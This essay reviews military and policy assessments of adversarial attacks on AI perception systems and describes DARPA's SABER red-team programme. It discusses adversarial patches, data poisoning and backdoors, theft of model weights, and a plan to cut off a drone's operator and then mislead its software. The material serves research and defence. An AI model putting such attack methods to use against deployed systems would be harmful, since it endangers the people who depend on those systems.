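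Two years later the warnings were much sharper. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, called the danger "serious, widespread, and already here". He opened with a scenario in which a terrorist sticks $1.50 worth of tape to stop signs so that self-driving cars see a green light. His report covered both altered inputs and poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. He argued that engineers can't fix these problems like ordinary bugs, because both attacks exploit the way models learn. He wanted regulators to make government users of AI assess the risk of attack and prepare a response.

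Comiter's main military analogy was the inflatable tanks that helped convince Germany in 1944 that the Allies would land at Calais. He compared German photo analysts to an AI system because both looked for familiar patterns. But the tanks fooled people, and making them didn't require access to a model's weights. The example is at least as much evidence that cheap decoys work as that calculated patterns do.

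In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) imagined an American tank brigade whose vision software mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire. The crews shoot at their own side and lose six soldiers, five tanks and five fighting vehicles. The story is based on a real event, but the tanks in that event had no such software, so it is evidence of how people make mistakes under fire. Their only example of a machine's error was a vision system that mistook a revolver for a mousetrap after someone rotated it. Rotation is the kind of crude trick that Gilmer and colleagues recommended trying first.

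Waltzman and Szayna had a better case on organisation. The team that the Pentagon set up in April 2017 to apply AI to its sensor data had no explicit mandate to detect or counter attempts to deceive the software. They wanted existing computer emergency teams to take on machine learning too. Strout (2019), in *The 3 major security threats to AI*, reported a similar complaint from Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who said that less than 1% of the money going into AI development addressed its vulnerabilities. This shows that the problem was neglected, but not that it was large.

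Other American assessments from this period used "adversarial attack" in different ways. The research organisation CNA (2020) called vulnerability to such attacks a major unsolved challenge, but it described changes too small for people to notice, which are of little use to a truck crew. *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, focused on feedback between automated systems, comparing it to stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading programs set each other off. Such feedback could be dangerous even if no one ever painted a truck to fool an AI system.

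In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI told Congress that attacks were already affecting commercial systems and that most developers treated protection as an afterthought. It recommended red teams, groups that play the enemy to find weaknesses. The commission's chairman was Eric Schmidt, whose company now makes the Hornet drone. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a staff college paper by a Marine Corps major, compared adversarial examples with data poisoning but tested the attacks only on simulated data.

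### RAND's verdict

Zhang and colleagues' RAND report, published in December 2022, was the first of these assessments to include substantial experiments. Waltzman and Szayna also worked at RAND, so RAND produced both a prominent warning and the main rebuttal within about three years.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk than academic research implies. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that the enemy could change only physical objects and signals. They reasoned that an enemy able to alter images inside the American network could also launch more destructive attacks there. That reasoning is sensible for comparing an intruder's options, but the conclusion doesn't cover intruders who want to stay hidden and might therefore prefer subtle changes to an image.

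The report's most general argument is about radar. An enemy with a suitable transmitter can add noise or false objects anywhere in a radar image, fooling both software and people, so it gains nothing by using noise that fools only software. The report concluded that, digital attacks aside, adding AI to a radar system doesn't seem to create a new weakness that an enemy would exploit in the field. This argument applies whenever a method that fools both software and people is available at a reasonable price, but a truck crew away from netted roads often has no such method.

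They overgeneralized when they wrote that a moving vehicle can't feasibly carry patches on its roof or in its camouflage paint. Du and colleagues had already tested roof patches that lowered a detector's scores for moving cars.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND were sceptical of the threat from adversarial attacks, but they still recommended that the Pentagon estimate what an attack on each of its models would cost an enemy, follow the academic research, and pay for support teams that can respond quickly when an attack appears.

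### How one desert trial became several sources

Hinton, a British artillery officer, wrote *Adversarial AI* (2023) for CETaS, the security research centre of the Alan Turing Institute. He asked whether the threat from adversarial attacks was "coming of age or overhyped", and thought they could become a significant vulnerability but would be very difficult to move from the laboratory to a battlefield.

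His most specific doubts come from RAND. He repeats the football-field estimate, and he wrongly reports an experiment in which models could identify a vehicle every 3.3 seconds even with adversarial patches woven into its camouflage paint. RAND calculated that figure using an assumed success rate. The team ran no such experiment and never tested camouflage paint.

Hinton also notes that some models failed in a desert. In the RAND trial, one model often labelled the Jeep a building, but it did so without any patch. This error is a weakness of the detector, and we can infer little from it about how hard the detector is to attack. His other objections, about changing angles and distances, are stronger.

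Later work still relies on the same figures. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, the 2025 paper from Sandia, cites RAND and the survey by Grosse and colleagues when it warns that academic attacks may fail in real situations. The survey included no outdoor tests of patterns, so RAND, Hinton and Sandia provide one sceptical finding, based on one Jeep on one desert property, rather than three.

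People who worry about these attacks also tend to cite one experiment, in which Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. Comiter cites it for his opening scene, although in his scene the stop sign becomes a green light. The National Academies use it to explain how small changes cause errors, Hinton describes what is evidently the same sign, and DARPA cites the paper in its plans. But Lu and colleagues tested two detectors on those signs, and the signs fooled neither.

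Hinton gives one example of a complete commercial system failing, which is stronger evidence than a classifier's score. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a small sticker on a 35 mph speed-limit sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 mph and accelerated.

### Two reports from 2023 and a few since

The National Academies committee found that existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to a model, and judged these unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's protected systems. Taken alone, this finding resembles RAND's conclusion, but the committee added later in the same chapter that an attack designed on a more accessible model may transfer to the protected one. The finding also describes the research too narrowly, since Ilyas and colleagues, among others, had been attacking models without such access for years.

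It also assumed an owner like the Air Force, which can keep a model on a guarded network. But the maker of a $500 drone sends the model over enemy lines and often loses it there.

The committee considered network intrusion the most likely way for an enemy to reach an AI component. It also worried about backdoors, where an attacker poisons the training data so that the model works normally until it meets a chosen trigger. Testers can't try every possible trigger. The committee wanted red teams in future research to study both an enemy who breaks into the network and one who stays outside and relies on camouflage, concealment and denial.

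*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarised a workshop that CSET and Stanford University held in July 2022. Participants from industry, universities and government agreed that attacks had mostly occurred in research settings, though there was some evidence that real hackers had exploited deep-learning systems. They expected the risk to grow as more organisations adopted AI, especially where an attack would earn money or give a state a strategic advantage. They thought there was too much uncertainty to propose sweeping legal changes.

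That forecast is plausible, and the spread of drones that search for their own targets has since given armies a better reason to try such attacks. But the workshop did not estimate how fast the risk would grow, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast has proved correct.

European researchers have mostly studied particular cases, such as Russia's striped trucks and TNO's digitally altered videos of tanks, rather than the threat as a whole.

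In a December 2025 article for The Forge, an Australian defence website, Shaza Arif argues that the threat extends to radar, sonar, logistics and even deterrence. She says a conflict could escalate by accident if false data makes one side misjudge the other. The argument is reasonable, but she cites no field trial, and her three references are a blog post, an online tutorial and an article of her own. Her most useful point is that human review protects against errors but reduces the speed that made AI attractive.

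*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET study by Sam Bresnick, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese defence experts also doubted how far they could trust AI in war. Their doubts were mostly about AI in general rather than painted patterns.

### How much of this is real disagreement?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from scope. The table compares what each group was writing about and whether it tested anything new.

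| Assessment | Attacks considered | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Comiter | Altered inputs and poisoning | None |
| Waltzman and Szayna | Any deception of machine learning | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Physical attempts to hide from cameras, radar and radio intercepts | On computers and outdoors |
| Hinton | Altered inputs, poisoning and copying a model through queries | None |
| National Academies | Network intrusion, poisoning, backdoors and camouflage | None |
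| Musser and colleagues | Vulnerabilities of AI systems in general | None |
| The Forge | Altered inputs, poisoning and copying a model through queries | None |

Suppose two analysts agree that, in a given war, an enemy has a 5% chance of success with a hiding pattern, a 10% chance with poisoned data and a 20% chance by breaking into the network. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80), or about 32%. The analysts could still disagree about the danger if one studies only hiding and calls the 5% risk small, while the other counts all three attacks and calls the 32% risk serious.

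Analysts disagree more substantially about repairs, as two reports co-written by Andrew Lohn show. Zhang and colleagues wrote that once someone has detected an attack, updating a model to resist that specific example is often trivial. Musser and colleagues warned that a fix may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at its ordinary work, or be impossible.

The two statements are consistent if the first is about one pattern and the second is about the underlying weakness. The National Academies likewise found that defences trained on known attacks don't work against new ones. RAND's optimism is therefore justified if an enemy needs months to find another pattern that works, but much less so if the enemy can produce one every week.

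Analysts also disagree about how much an enemy will know and how much that knowledge matters. RAND and the National Academies both count the need for inside knowledge as an obstacle for attackers. RAND's small experiment suggested that such knowledge mattered little, but Richards and colleagues found that it mattered a great deal. Settling the question requires attacking real military models with different amounts of information, as RAND recommended and DARPA now plans to do.

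### From building defences to playing the enemy

DARPA first funded defences against adversarial attacks, announcing a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in 2019. Earlier defences had each targeted a specific, known attack. Hinton explains that GARD aimed for broader defences that would work against many kinds of attack.

The GARD programme's most visible products were tools for other researchers, including Armory, a platform for testing attacks and defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used software library. These tools make defences easier to compare, but researchers still lack a general defence.

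In March 2025 DARPA announced SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. Its manager, US Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said in the agency's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody had fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm in battle.

Like RAND's report, the programme starts from the observation that adversarial attacks, in the words of DARPA's *SABER* page, "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Zhang and colleagues took the difficulty of using such attacks as a sign of low risk, whereas DARPA concludes that the risk is largely unknown. DARPA's conclusion is more cautious, because almost no one had tried the attacks on a complete military system. Its statement now needs a small qualification, because Xie and colleagues have used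 a patterned umbrella to capture or crash commercial drones, though not in battle.

### A ground vehicle and a drone

SABER consists of two series of exercises. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), divides the work among three teams:

- Companies and researchers develop attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit.
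- The owners of existing autonomous systems make them available as targets.
- A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the damage.

The contractors and the government team form the red team. In the first series, they try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. The vehicle will probably have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar and radar. In the second, they try to make a rotary-wing drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The drone will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras.

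Each series lasts nine months, with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses only existing techniques, to provide a baseline. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each event will last at least seven days.

The red team can combine painted patches with hacking and electronic warfare, but it must attack the AI rather than simply take over the vehicle's steering. It may steal a model's weights to design a better patch, or tamper with the images the model receives. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) presents a plan for the drone that includes cutting off the human operator electronically and then misleading the software that takes over. A truck crew with a jammer and a painted roof would be attempting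 a simple version of this attack.

DARPA will also vary how much the red team knows, from white-box access to what it calls hidden-box access, which apparently means no access at all. This could show how much less effective an attack on a real military system becomes when the attacker has to guess, which civilian experiments have not measured.

Measuring that reliably will take many missions. By the formula used earlier for striped trucks, detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 30% requires about 42 missions with the attack and 42 without, or 12 a day for a week. Testing four levels of access against the same baseline would take 210 missions, or 30 a day.

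The ground exercise won't test RAND's verdict directly, because the red team can slow a vehicle without hiding anything, by making its software detect an obstacle on an empty track. If the vehicle slows, DARPA will have shown that deception works, which RAND left for later study. The drone's strike missions are closer to the case of a hidden truck.

### How the red team keeps score

DARPA wants to know more than whether an attack works. Bastian's slides define the red team's effectiveness as

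R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower value means more damage. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale. The θ weights add up to one and set how much each of the three counts.

If the weights are equal, an attack halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5), and T and C are 0.6 and 0.4, then R is 1 / 0.5, or 2. The red team aims to raise R above the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. To gain 40% through damage alone, it would have to cut the vehicle to about 7% of its normal speed. It could achieve the same gain by reducing time and cost by 43% without slowing the vehicle any further.

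Counting cost is a clear improvement on laboratory studies that report only a success rate. But R may rise only because the red team's costs have fallen, so anyone judging the military danger needs to see P separately.

The slides also mistakenly use the drone's mission failure rate to measure its performance under attack, so a more damaging attack would raise P and lower the red team's score. If a drone normally succeeds on 80% of missions and an attack cuts this to 40%, P should be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. With the failure rate, P would be 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, while an attack with no effect would give 0.25, a better result for the red team. DARPA presumably means the success rate under attack.

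Even a high score wouldn't show that calculated patterns are worth buying, because SABER leaves out conventional cyber and electronic attacks that don't affect the AI. An ordinary jammer might do more damage for the same money. DARPA could cheaply add some of the missing comparisons by also driving the vehicle past random stripes and plain tarpaulins.

### Contracts, but no public results

DARPA planned to start in November 2025, but the first contracts reported in the press came in February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) listed them as $3.9 million for BAE Systems and $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead the development of physical attacks and take part in field tests. It is working with Scientific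 Systems Company, an autonomous systems specialist.

The headline about defending AI is misleading. When asked whether SABER would also work on defences, DARPA said it was interested only in assessing vulnerabilities. The red team will tell the systems' owners what it finds, but the programme will not make those systems more robust.

The whole programme should take 24 months, including 18 for the two series. If it began with the February contracts, SABER will run until early 2028. DARPA appears to have published no results by early December 2026.

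DARPA may never publish the most important results. The exercises require a Secret clearance, and contractors need the agency's approval before they publish anything. DARPA would have good reason to withhold an attack that works on American drones. It might also withhold one that fails, since publishing it would tell an enemy what not to try. Outsiders may learn more from what the Pentagon does next, such as whether it starts to require tests with painted targets before it buys a drone.
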